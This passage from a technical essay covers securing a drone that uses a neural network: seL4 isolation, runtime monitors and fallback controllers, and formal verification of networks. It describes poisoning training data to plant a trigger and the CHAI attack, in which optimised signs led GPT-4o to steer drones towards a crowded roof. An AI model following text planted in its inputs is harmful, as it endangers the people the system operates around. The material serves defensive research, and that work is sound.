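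Kleppmann replies that a specification is much easier to write than a proof, so moving the difficulty there is still progress. That is right for properties such as "the program does not crash", which a reviewer can understand quickly. It is less convincing for a flight controller, whose specification might run to thousands of lines and depend on how the aircraft behaves in a crosswind.

Keles is optimistic about formal verification and mainly wants people to state which properties they have proved and what the proof assumes, instead of calling a program verified. Keles credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with stating these limits. The seL4 project has long done the same, so a drone designer can find out that the kernel's boot code is unproved before relying on the kernel.

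When proofs take little effort to produce, it also becomes more practical to test a specification by breaking the program on purpose and having an AI system attempt a new proof for each broken copy. A successful proof shows that the specification allows the defect. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the specification may rule out the defect or the system may have missed a proof.

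## Running a learned component on a verified platform

Proofs need a specification even when they take less work, and a neural network that chooses landing spots has no complete one. A designer can still run the unverified network on seL4 and use the kernel to limit the harm it can do.

Suppose the drone from the earlier examples now delivers parcels, and a neural network uses camera images to choose a landing spot. The network runs on Linux in a virtual machine, together with its libraries and the drivers for the camera and graphics processor. The encryption component still holds the key and operates the radio. In the earlier design, the camera software had no channel to the flight controller, but now it needs one. The virtual machine's only channel is a shared memory frame that the flight controller can read. The virtual machine can write two numbers there, giving the landing spot's distance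 east and north of the delivery address.

How much seL4 helps depends on the threat:

| Threat | Guarantee from seL4 | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in the vision software | Integrity of the other components | The malware sends a dangerous landing spot |
| Tampering with the network's weights | Integrity, but only against other components | Someone changes the stored file, or malware in the same virtual machine changes the copy in memory |
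| Theft of the radio key | Confidentiality | The key leaks through timing |
| Starvation of the flight controller | Reserved processor time | The flight controller waits for memory |
| Poisoned training data | None | The network prefers spots the attacker chose |
| A deceptive pattern on the ground | None | The network misreads the scene |
| An ordinary misjudgment | None | The drone lands somewhere dangerous |

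### Attacks on the drone's software

Malware could enter the virtual machine through an infected machine-learning library or a bug in the camera driver. It would then control the network and all of Linux, but the integrity theorem rules out any change to the flight controller's memory. The HACMS attackers failed to get past a similar barrier. The malware could still send the drone a request to land anywhere.

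The designer can reduce this danger by allowing fewer possible messages. Two 32-bit numbers can encode 2⁶⁴ landing spots. If the flight controller keeps a list of eight surveyed spots and accepts only a number from 1 to 8, malware can do no worse than choose the worst of the eight. But the drone then loses much of the benefit of a network that can find new landing spots.

An attacker might also change the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which alters its behaviour without altering any code. The kernel prevents other components from changing the weights in memory. It can also make that memory read-only for the virtual machine, but this does little against malware inside the virtual machine, which can run the network with different weights. The theorems don't cover a weights file stored on a memory card, but a small separate component could check the file's digital signature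 before take-off to confirm that it is the one the manufacturer signed.

The virtual machine cannot access the radio key, as in the earlier design. Linux and the network also use a virtual processor and a floating-point unit, whose contents can stay in physical registers when the kernel switches to another component. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft writes in an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026) that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm had to cover both for the first time. The proofs do not protect keys that the designer puts inside the virtual machine.

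A neural network can also use enough processor time to delay the flight controller. A fixed timetable or the budgets in the mixed-criticality kernel can prevent this, but both control only processor time. The network also moves a lot of data in and out of memory, so the flight controller may get its full share of the processor and still run slowly because it is waiting for memory.

### Poisoned data, deceptive signs and mistakes

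An attacker who can add pictures to the training data could compromise the drone without touching it. They could add photographs of roads with a blue tarpaulin on them, all labelled as good landing spots. The trained network might do well in every ordinary test but rate any surface with a blue tarpaulin as a better landing spot. The manufacturer would then sign the weights, the drone would accept the signature, and seL4 would keep other components from interfering with the network. These protections would all work as designed but would not stop the attack, because it took place before any of them applied.

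Other attackers can deceive a network that nobody has tampered with. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and a written question and answers in words. In a simulated emergency, the drone had to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one, and the attacker placed a sign on the crowded roof. The attacker could not touch the drone or break into its software, but knew the instructions the drone gave the model and could test signs on the model beforehand.

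A program searched for a good sign by testing combinations of words and colours on sample pictures, then trying more combinations like those that worked best. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the drone never chose the crowded roof without a sign, but the finished sign made it do so in 73% of the sample pictures and 71% of new ones. The right words in plain colours worked about a quarter of the time, and carefully chosen colours with poor words worked 6% of the time.

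Another test used printed signs and a small robot car with another vehicle in its way. GPT-4o produced an instruction to drive on in 88% of cases when the sign was on the other vehicle, compared with 4% when there was no sign. One answer included the risk of a collision but still concluded from the words "PROCEED ONWARD" that moving forward was safe.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Defences are improving too. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a defence that compares the words on a sign with the rest of the picture. In a drone-landing test, it rejected a misleading sign because people were visible at the landing site. A system cannot ignore all signs, because some are useful. In a driving test, the unprotected model drove on despite a "Road Closed" sign, while the protected one stopped.

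Networks also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *OpenFlyV2* (2026) presents a model that runs entirely on board a drone and follows instructions in ordinary language. In simulation, it did better than the four other navigation methods it was compared with. The researchers also flew it in 10 real environments, including parks and factories, and recorded 140 failures. Misidentification was one of the two main causes. A verified kernel would not have prevented the misidentifications, because it does not affect how the model interprets images.

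### Harmful but permitted messages

Isolation limits which channels a component can use, but the integrity theorem does not cover the values the component writes to them. If the virtual machine is allowed to write to the landing frame, it can write the position of a playground as well as that of an empty lawn.

The same is true of messages from people. The HACMS researchers deliberately did not try to stop an authorized operator from crashing the aircraft. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. In a stealthy attack, someone sends a drone valid commands that cause harm. The attacker might be a disgruntled employee at the ground station, whose commands pass every authentication check. Amorim and colleagues assumed that the attacker also controlled some of the drone's software, such as its Linux network drivers, but not the autopilot.

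They studied three attacks on PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used autopilots that take commands in a protocol called MAVLink:

- **Unsafe settings.** PX4 limits how fast the drone can pitch its nose up or down. The default limit is 220 degrees per second, and an operator can raise it to 1,800. Earlier researchers had found that a value of 221 could crash the drone if two other settings were high. An attacker can therefore crash it with a series of commands that each stay within the permitted range.
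- **A badly timed parachute.** ArduPilot's documentation requires that the drone not be climbing when it releases its parachute. Earlier researchers found that the software did not enforce this.
- **Leftover waypoints.** In one reported incident, a pilot had trouble uploading a flight plan and sent a second one. The drone began the second plan but then started following waypoints from the first. An attacker could cause this on purpose.

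For their defence, Amorim and colleagues put the network software and the autopilot in separate Linux virtual machines on seL4. A monitor called DATUM, on the autopilot's side, checks each command against additional rules, such as a ban on releasing the parachute during a climb. Isolation alone would let harmful commands through, but without it an attacker who controlled Linux could bypass the monitor and send commands straight to the autopilot.

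*Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025), which introduced the DATUM monitor, formalizes a large part of MAVLink, a protocol with more than 200 message types.

Amorim and colleagues tested the design in simulation on a route with 25 waypoints:

| | Linux alone | Separate virtual machines on seL4 | With the monitor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArduPilot: message delay | 3.4 ms | 3.8 ms | 4.1 ms |
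| PX4: message delay | 1.0 ms | 6.7 ms | 6.9 ms |
| ArduPilot: memory | 39 MB | 71 MB | 85 MB |
| PX4: memory | 90 MB | 121 MB | 135 MB |

The monitor itself added only about a quarter of a millisecond. Amorim and colleagues attribute most of the performance overhead to the way the two virtual machines exchange data, which they expect to improve.

The monitor detected all three attacks, but this is modest evidence. The researchers already knew the attacks when they designed the rules, and they did not test any attack that lacked a rule. They also acknowledge that a rule can block a useful command, since a skilled pilot might release the parachute early to avoid a head-on crash.

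The rule for the pitch limit shows how hard it is to write a good rule. As printed, it requires the limit to be at most the product of three other settings, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. One of those settings is zero by default, which makes the product zero. The rule would then reject every positive limit, including the default of 220, whatever weights an engineer chose.

A later monitor compiles its rules to C, which suits a drone's small processors better. Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors*, report that its delay in simulation is about a quarter of DATUM's. They have tested it only on uploading flight plans and have not yet proved that the generated C enforces its specification.

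For the delivery drone, a monitor could easily check that the landing spot is within range. Checking that nobody is standing there is much harder, because the monitor would also have to recognise people.

### The INSPECTA demonstration

Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, has run its multi-drone autonomy software, RapidEdge, on seL4. One operator sets a goal for several drones, and RapidEdge divides the work among them and sends each drone's autopilot guidance on speed, banking and climbing. Collins also leads INSPECTA, a project within DARPA's PROVERS program.

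*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how the team ran unmodified RapidEdge on Linux in a virtual machine on seL4. They used a development board with the same kind of processor as most current RapidEdge systems and connected it to a simulator of the aircraft and sensors. RapidEdge completed a surveillance mission with several drones, and its behaviour matched an earlier flight demonstration.

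The demonstration showed that engineers can move existing autonomy software onto seL4 without rewriting it. This is also useful for learned components, because the software around them is large and changes often. However, Cofer describes planning and coordination software and doesn't mention a neural network.

The demonstration also did not test security. Cofer lists isolation and a smaller attack surface as benefits but reports no attack on the system. Having only one interface to the virtual machine gives an attacker fewer ways in. But the virtual machine contained the program that sends commands to the autopilot, so an attacker who got in could steer the aircraft using permitted messages. Klein and colleagues made a similar point about Little Bird, where moving the old software into one virtual machine was only a first step.

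RapidEdge also needs several processor cores to run at full speed, but seL4's multicore support was still under development. The team therefore ran one virtual machine on seL4 and emulated two other RapidEdge applications elsewhere. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney reports in a poster abstract for the seL4 Summit that the lock in seL4's multicore kernel can add about 50% overhead to critical operations. Zhu proposes running a separate kernel on each core instead.

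Collins plans to add a firewall, a monitor for the software's behaviour and a separate virtual machine for new functions. Cofer's *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* describes a wider plan to divide the mission software among several virtual machines and move selected critical parts out of them. By 2026, researchers had extended HAMR to generate monitors from a system's contracts and were applying it to RapidEdge. These additions would improve security more than the original move to seL4, because they would limit what an intruder could do with the software's legitimate channels.

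### Graphics processors and their drivers

Large neural networks usually run on a graphics processor (GPU) or a similar accelerator, which needs a lot of software. *GPUReplay* (Park and Lin, 2021) describes the software for Arm's Mali GPUs. The driver has 45,000 lines of code, about four times as many as seL4, and a separate 48-megabyte program translates applications' requests into GPU commands. In 2020, people reported 46 vulnerabilities in GPU software.

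Like the camera, a GPU can access memory directly, so a virtual machine contains this software only if an IOMMU restricts the device. Without an IOMMU, the designer has to trust both the driver and the device, as a reply on the seL4 mailing list explains. *IOMMU solutions for seL4* (Qiu and Mao, 2023) describes support for an IOMMU on Arm. In 2026, Heiser's group was still working on what it calls a clean model for IOMMU support.

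*seL4, Microkit, and Alpine Linux on the Jetson AGX Orin Devkit* (Potanin, 2026) shows how easily this protection can be missing. Potanin got seL4 running on the Jetson, an Nvidia computer with a GPU and 12 processor cores, and gave a Linux virtual machine direct control of the network hardware. Everything worked, but the IOMMU was letting the device's memory accesses through unchecked, so software in the virtual machine could have made the network hardware write to any physical address, including the kernel's memory.

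Potanin fixed this by moving the network driver into a separate trusted component of about 1,700 lines, so the virtual machine now has access only to a simulated network device. This would be much harder for the GPU, because CUDA, which runs neural networks and other programs on Nvidia GPUs, needs Nvidia's own version of Linux and its drivers. Potanin plans to run those in a virtual machine with direct control of the GPU, which would bring back the original danger unless the IOMMU restricts what the GPU can reach. This work was unfinished as of April 2026. The seL4 project's own driver framework has no general solution yet either; Trustworthy Systems' *Research on Device Drivers* lists GPU support only for two-dimensional graphics.

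A GPU can also depend on firmware that serves the whole computer. Ghaf's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin GPU Passthrough to gpu-vm* describes a different system that gives a virtual machine control of a Jetson GPU. The GPU driver must send requests to the firmware to control clocks, resets and power, so Ghaf's developers added a program that forwards only those on a fixed list. Without such a filter, malware might be able to switch off hardware that the flight controller needs.

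How far the GPU enlarges the trusted computing base depends on the claim:

| Claim | What must work correctly, besides the processor and seL4 |
|---|---|
| The vision software cannot change the flight controller, with an IOMMU | The IOMMU, the code that configures it, and any shared firmware and its filter |
| The vision software cannot change the flight controller, without an IOMMU | The GPU, its driver and all other software that can control it, including Linux, and any shared firmware |
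| The landing spot is the one the network computed from the camera image | Linux, the camera and its driver, the machine-learning libraries, and the GPU and its software |

An IOMMU can keep the GPU software out of the trusted computing base for the flight controller's integrity, but the correctness of the network's output still depends on that software.

Replaying recorded GPU work can reduce the amount of software that a neural network's correct output depends on. Most neural networks send the GPU the same sequence of jobs for every input, so Park and Lin run a network once on a developer's machine and record the commands and memory contents that reach the GPU. On the device, a 50-kilobyte program replays the recording with new input, replacing the original driver and the 48-megabyte program. In tests on 33 neural networks, execution took between 68% less and 15% more time than with the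 original software. A recording normally works only on the same model of GPU, although small changes can adapt it to others in the same family.

Other designs use TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that separates a protected area from the ordinary operating system. *TZ-LLM* (2025) runs language models in this area but gives the accelerator's driver access only to the accelerator's own registers, much as seL4 would. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) goes further for small devices by leaving the neural-network library out of the trusted code. The trusted code shrinks from 34,865 lines to 1,523 and stays the same size whichever network the device runs.

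## Verified monitors and fallback controllers

The delivery drone's neural network can steer it towards a wall even when the network runs on a verified kernel. Runtime assurance limits the harm by monitoring this untrusted controller and switching to a trusted one, called the fallback, before the drone crosses a safety limit. The fallback can be much simpler than the network because it only has to keep the drone safe, for example by braking to a hover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than verifying the controller.

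### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers and update control software safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), and later applied it to deep learning.

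Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with a sorting problem. A programmer has proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks in a single pass that they are in order. If the fast program gets the order wrong or takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the result is always correct.

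A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether it is correct. Sha's monitor therefore checks where the command would take the machine. It rejects any command that might lead to a state the simple controller could not handle, and accepts all others. In Sha's real example, the Boeing 777, the sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the limits of a secondary controller based on the 747's, which engineers trusted after 25 years of use.

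### When the monitor must switch

Let S be the set of safe states, and let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine in S from then on. A drone flying at full speed towards a wall one metre away is still in S, because it has not hit anything, but it is no longer in R.

Let T be the time until the next check plus any delay before the fallback takes effect. When the machine is in state x, the monitor may leave the learned controller in charge only if:

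Every state the machine could reach from x within time T, whatever the learned controller does, is in R.

If the condition holds at one check but fails at the next, the monitor switches to the fallback controller while the machine is still in R. The machine therefore stays safe, provided the condition held at the start.

Suppose the drone flies towards a wall at 15 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and has a T of 0.2 seconds. It travels 15 × 0.2 = 3 metres before it starts to brake and another 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres before it stops, so the monitor must switch while the wall is at least 25.5 metres away. If the range sensor can overestimate the distance by up to 2 metres, the monitor must switch at a reading of 27.5 metres. If the monitor switched only at a true distance of 10 metres, the drone would still hit the wall at more than 12 m/s.

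These figures hold only if the drone cannot speed up during the 0.2 seconds. If the network could accelerate it at 5 m/s², the drone would reach 16 m/s, travel 3.1 metres before braking and need 25.6 metres to stop. The switching distance would rise to 28.7 metres, or 30.7 with the sensor error. The designer must use the larger figure or add a trusted speed limiter.

### Protecting the monitor

Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, and that both run on time. If the monitor ran in the same virtual machine as the network, malware could change the switching distance from 27.5 metres to zero. On seL4, the designer can isolate the monitor and fallback from the network, let only trusted code command the motors, and reserve processor time for that code.

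Even a short delay can cause a crash. Suppose the network's software delays the monitor by 0.3 seconds just as the range sensor reads 27.5 metres and the wall is really 25.5 metres away. The drone now travels 7.5 metres before braking, which leaves 18 metres to stop. It hits the wall at √(15² − 2 × 5 × 18) = √45, or about 6.7 m/s.

With this protection, the argument for the switching rule needs no assumptions about the network, so it holds even if the network was poorly trained or an attacker has replaced its weights.

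### Proving the monitor correct

A programmer could still get the switching formula wrong. KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for systems that combine a computer's discrete decisions with continuous motion. Users write such a system as a program α that repeats two steps any number of times. The controller makes a choice, and then the physical state follows differential equations for a while. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α.

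Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use a water tank as their example. Let x be the water level and m the maximum. At least once every ε seconds, the controller chooses a flow f, which is positive when the tank is filling. The model allows any choice that satisfies:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

In ε seconds, the level can rise by at most ε × (m − x)/ε = m − x, so it cannot exceed m. If the level is at most m before a step, it is therefore at most m after it, and by induction the tank never overflows.

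This theorem covers every controller that obeys the rule, but a neural network might break it. The ModelPlex method turns the model into a condition on measured values and proves that, whenever the condition holds, the safety theorem applies to the real system's latest step. Part of the condition checks that the controller chose a permitted flow. Another part checks that the tank still behaves as the model describes, and it fails if the level rises faster than f accounts for, perhaps because rain is getting in. The fallback takes over if either check fails. If the second check fails, however, the fallback is sure to work only if the real tank differs from the model by a limited amount.

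Checking the physics matters because a proof applies only to its model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that proving a model of a bouncing ball and then renaming the file "car" does not make any car safer.

The monitor also has to run as machine code, whose arithmetic differs from real-number arithmetic. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the proof to the executable program and tested the result on ordinary commercial robots. It also used Isabelle/HOL to cross-check KeYmaera X.

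### A neural network on the highway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies these methods to a simulated car that follows another in a single lane. A neural network chooses whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate.

Prebet and colleagues' safety condition compares where a car and the one in front of it would stop. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as any car can, while the following car reacts late and brakes only as hard as its brakes guarantee. For example, if both cars travel at 30 m/s, the front car might brake at 8 m/s², while the following car is guaranteed only 5 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay. The following car then travels 6 metres before braking and 90 metres while braking, for a total of 96. The front car stops in about 56 metres, so the gap must be at least 40 metres. Prebet and colleagues proved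 that a controller that obeys this condition never hits the front car, however long the trip.

They then ran 1,000 simulations in which the front car made an emergency stop. In one version, a monitor replaced unsafe actions with the fallback. In another, a shield selected the safe action that the network ranked highest.

| | Network alone | With monitor and fallback | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
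| Crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

The network did so badly because front cars in its training simulator rarely braked hard. The monitor did not need any information about this weakness to correct it.

The result is impressive, but the tests began only in states where the car could still avoid a crash. The monitor was also a Python program without VeriPhy's guarantees about the executable. The simulator did not match the proof's model, and a real road might not either. In the simulator's usual configuration, the "brake" action only lowered a target speed, so a car with a speed of 10 and a target of 20 would accelerate to 15. Prebet and colleagues had to train a new network with real braking. They also had to relax the shield's checks, because the simulator broke the model's rules so often that the shield would have been inactive most of the time.

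### Shielding during training

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Errors are dangerous if it learns on a real machine, and a penalty for crashing affects what it learns only after a crash. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues instead block unsafe actions from the start.

Shielding treats safety as a game between the controller and its environment. A program computes the states from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then forbids exactly the actions that might lead out of these states. It can either give a learning controller a list of safe actions to choose from or replace any unsafe action the controller chooses.

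In one example, a learner controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The shield does not let the learner open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres and bring the level to 99, the highest the model treats as safe. When the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, so that it can lose 3 litres during three seconds with the valve closed and still have 1 left. Within these limits, the learner can look for the most energy-efficient schedule.

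Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on this tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the video game Seaquest. The shields for the tank, the grid worlds and the car each took at most two seconds to compute. The shielded car never hit a wall and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield enforced rules about when a submarine must surface and did not change the score.

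The learner may never learn to avoid the actions that its shield blocks, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The shield also requires a model of the environment, and Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main drawback. The guarantee no longer applies if the environment departs from the model, for example if a water tank leaks faster than the model allows.

Newer tools reduce this work for simulated worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically, even for a simulated slippery cliff where the same action can have different results. Users set the maximum risk the shield accepts. A real street has no program from which a tool could generate such a model.

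### Boeing's taxiing system

Under DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, Collins Aerospace built runtime assurance for a Boeing system that steers an aircraft on the ground. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimate the same distance without the network:

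| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's measured velocity | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When both others are unavailable |

Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. It helps determine when the system should return to normal operation after an intervention.

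The system can order the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down is useful because stopping on a runway is undesirable. At half the speed, the aircraft needs a quarter of the braking distance, and the network and monitors have more time to improve their estimates. Collins used formal specifications to generate the code that selects a monitor and chooses the response, with proofs that the code is correct.

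To test the system, the researchers deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version on only morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another on only afternoon images and had it steer at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer shows individual runs but gives no failure rate, so the demonstration shows that the design can catch a serious defect but not how often it would miss one.

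Boeing demonstrated learned taxiing and runway-safety systems on a Cessna Caravan in separate tests with the European Union's aviation regulator, as Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*. The project aimed to establish what regulators should require of such systems.

### The ASTM F3269 standard

Collins based its design on F3269, a standard that ASTM published in 2017 and revised in 2021. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, covers any "complex function" not built to normal aviation standards, including machine learning. The designer surrounds the function with a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions (fallbacks), a switch, and an input manager that checks incoming data.

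The standard distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must never cross from the earlier threshold at which the monitor switches to the fallback controller. For the drone, the limit is the wall and the threshold is the 27.5-metre reading. The designer must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

The designer must also work out the conditions in which the protection applies. The system may operate only when at least one monitor and at least one fallback work. If the drone's range sensor fails in fog and its fallback cannot cope with winds above 10 m/s, the drone may fly only when there is no fog and the wind is no stronger than 10 m/s.

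In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's revision, write that the monitor, switch and fallback need the same level of assurance the complex function would have needed. If a bad steering command could destroy the aircraft, all three must meet the strictest development standard. ASTM F3269 does not require a machine-checked proof, but a proof is one way to provide strong evidence.

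ASTM's main example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. The unassured component here is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

### Sensors, fallbacks and the cost of caution

A verified monitor can still fail if its sensors are wrong. The 27.5-metre rule assumes that the range reading is never more than 2 metres too long. Nobody can guarantee that if a neural network estimates the range from a camera image. The input manager in F3269 helps by comparing readings with each other and rejecting impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. A false but plausible heading, such as 90 degrees, is harder to catch. Boeing's taxiing system selects the estimate with the highest confidence, so it might choose a position from a forged GPS signal that looked precise over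 a correct estimate from the camera.

Running several copies of a learned component helps little if they share the same flaw. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends using different algorithms or types of sensor. It applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control.

Runtime assurance also needs a safe fallback. A quadcopter can hover until its battery runs low, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. In Prebet and colleagues' model, the fallback is to brake when the other car is in front and accelerate when it is behind. The model contains only two cars. If a car has one close in front and another close behind, both actions may be unsafe.

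Cautious assumptions also reduce performance. If a strong tailwind can reduce the drone's braking to 3 m/s², the switching distance becomes 3 + 37.5 + 2 = 42.5 metres. A designer who uses this figure all year will make the drone brake 15 metres too early on calm days. If the range sensor reaches only 30 metres, the same assumption limits the drone to about 12 m/s, compared with almost 16 m/s in calm air.

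*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for mobile robots that reduces this drawback by recomputing the safe region as conditions change and choosing among several fallbacks. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when a neural network trained to imitate another controller was driving. The drone's designer could similarly use 27.5 metres in calm air, but would then have to trust the wind measurement.

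### Harms that are hard to monitor

Monitoring works well for collisions because engineers can describe them with positions and speeds. Many other harms cannot be described this way. For example, a drone that films through a bedroom window or leaves medicine with the wrong person may stay within every limit on its motion.

Sometimes a designer can approximate a harm with a physical region. To keep the delivery drone from landing among children, the designer could forbid landings within 50 metres of every playground on a map. The monitor could enforce this rule reliably, but the rule would not protect children playing on an ordinary lawn, and it would prevent some harmless deliveries.

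Cofer asks whether engineers can, in general, define monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the learned component. They can when the monitor only has to check the distance to a wall, but a monitor that protects children anywhere would probably need its own neural network to recognise them.

A second network may still be worth having. If each network misses a child in one of every hundred landings, and their errors are independent, both will miss the child in only one of every ten thousand landings. But networks trained on similar images tend to make similar errors, and an attacker can search for a pattern that makes both fail.

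## Proving properties of neural networks

Runtime monitors are designed on the assumption that a network might do anything. Researchers can sometimes rule out some behaviours by proving properties of the network itself. A trained network is a fixed calculation made of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, so researchers can reason about it mathematically, as they do about C code. It is hard to find properties that are both worth proving and possible to write down.

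### Robustness and input-output properties

A network is locally robust at an input x if no input within distance ε of x changes its decision. The distance is usually the largest change to any single input value. For a network f, the property is:

If |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then f(x′) = f(x).

Suppose the delivery drone's network labels a photograph "clear lawn". Colour values in a digital photograph run from 0 to 255. If the network is robust at this photograph with ε = 2/255, raising or lowering any or all of the values by up to two steps cannot change the label.

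An input-output property is more general. It holds if every input in a certain region produces an output that satisfies a certain condition. For a network that receives the drone's speed and its distance from a wall, one such property is that the network always brakes when the speed is at least 15 m/s and the wall is within 25.5 metres.

### A network with two neurons

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The following network has two ReLU neurons, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

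y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The aim is to prove that y ≤ 1. Bound propagation computes a range for each value in the network, layer by layer. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. So does the other neuron's output, which gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at once. That cannot happen, since one difference is always the negative of the other.

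Case splitting solves the problem. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron outputs 0, so y = x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1.

Tighter bounds sometimes make the split unnecessary. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. The inputs cancel, so y ≤ 1. The best current verifiers propagate linear bounds like these and split neurons into cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

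### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU neuron has two cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of these in practice, but probably not for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and finding one would give such an algorithm for all of them.

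Their proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU neuron can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

For each clause, the network computes 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. It then adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total can reach n only if some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Extra neurons prevent inputs between 0 and 1 from producing a total of n when no such choice exists. A tool that could always determine quickly whether a network's output can reach n could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

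Checking a counterexample is easy, because one only has to run the network on it.

### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system had used a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Researchers had replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers as input, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

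Earlier verifiers could handle only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to violate the ReLU function, then corrects them. It splits a neuron into separate active and inactive cases only after five corrections. After it split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds on neuron values were often enough to determine which case applied to each of the others.

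| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
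| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed an inconsistency also seen in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Thirty-five networks violated another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the property needed correcting rather than the networks.

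Robustness proofs became much slower as the allowed change to the input grew. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds when the allowed change was 0.01 and four hours when it was 0.1.

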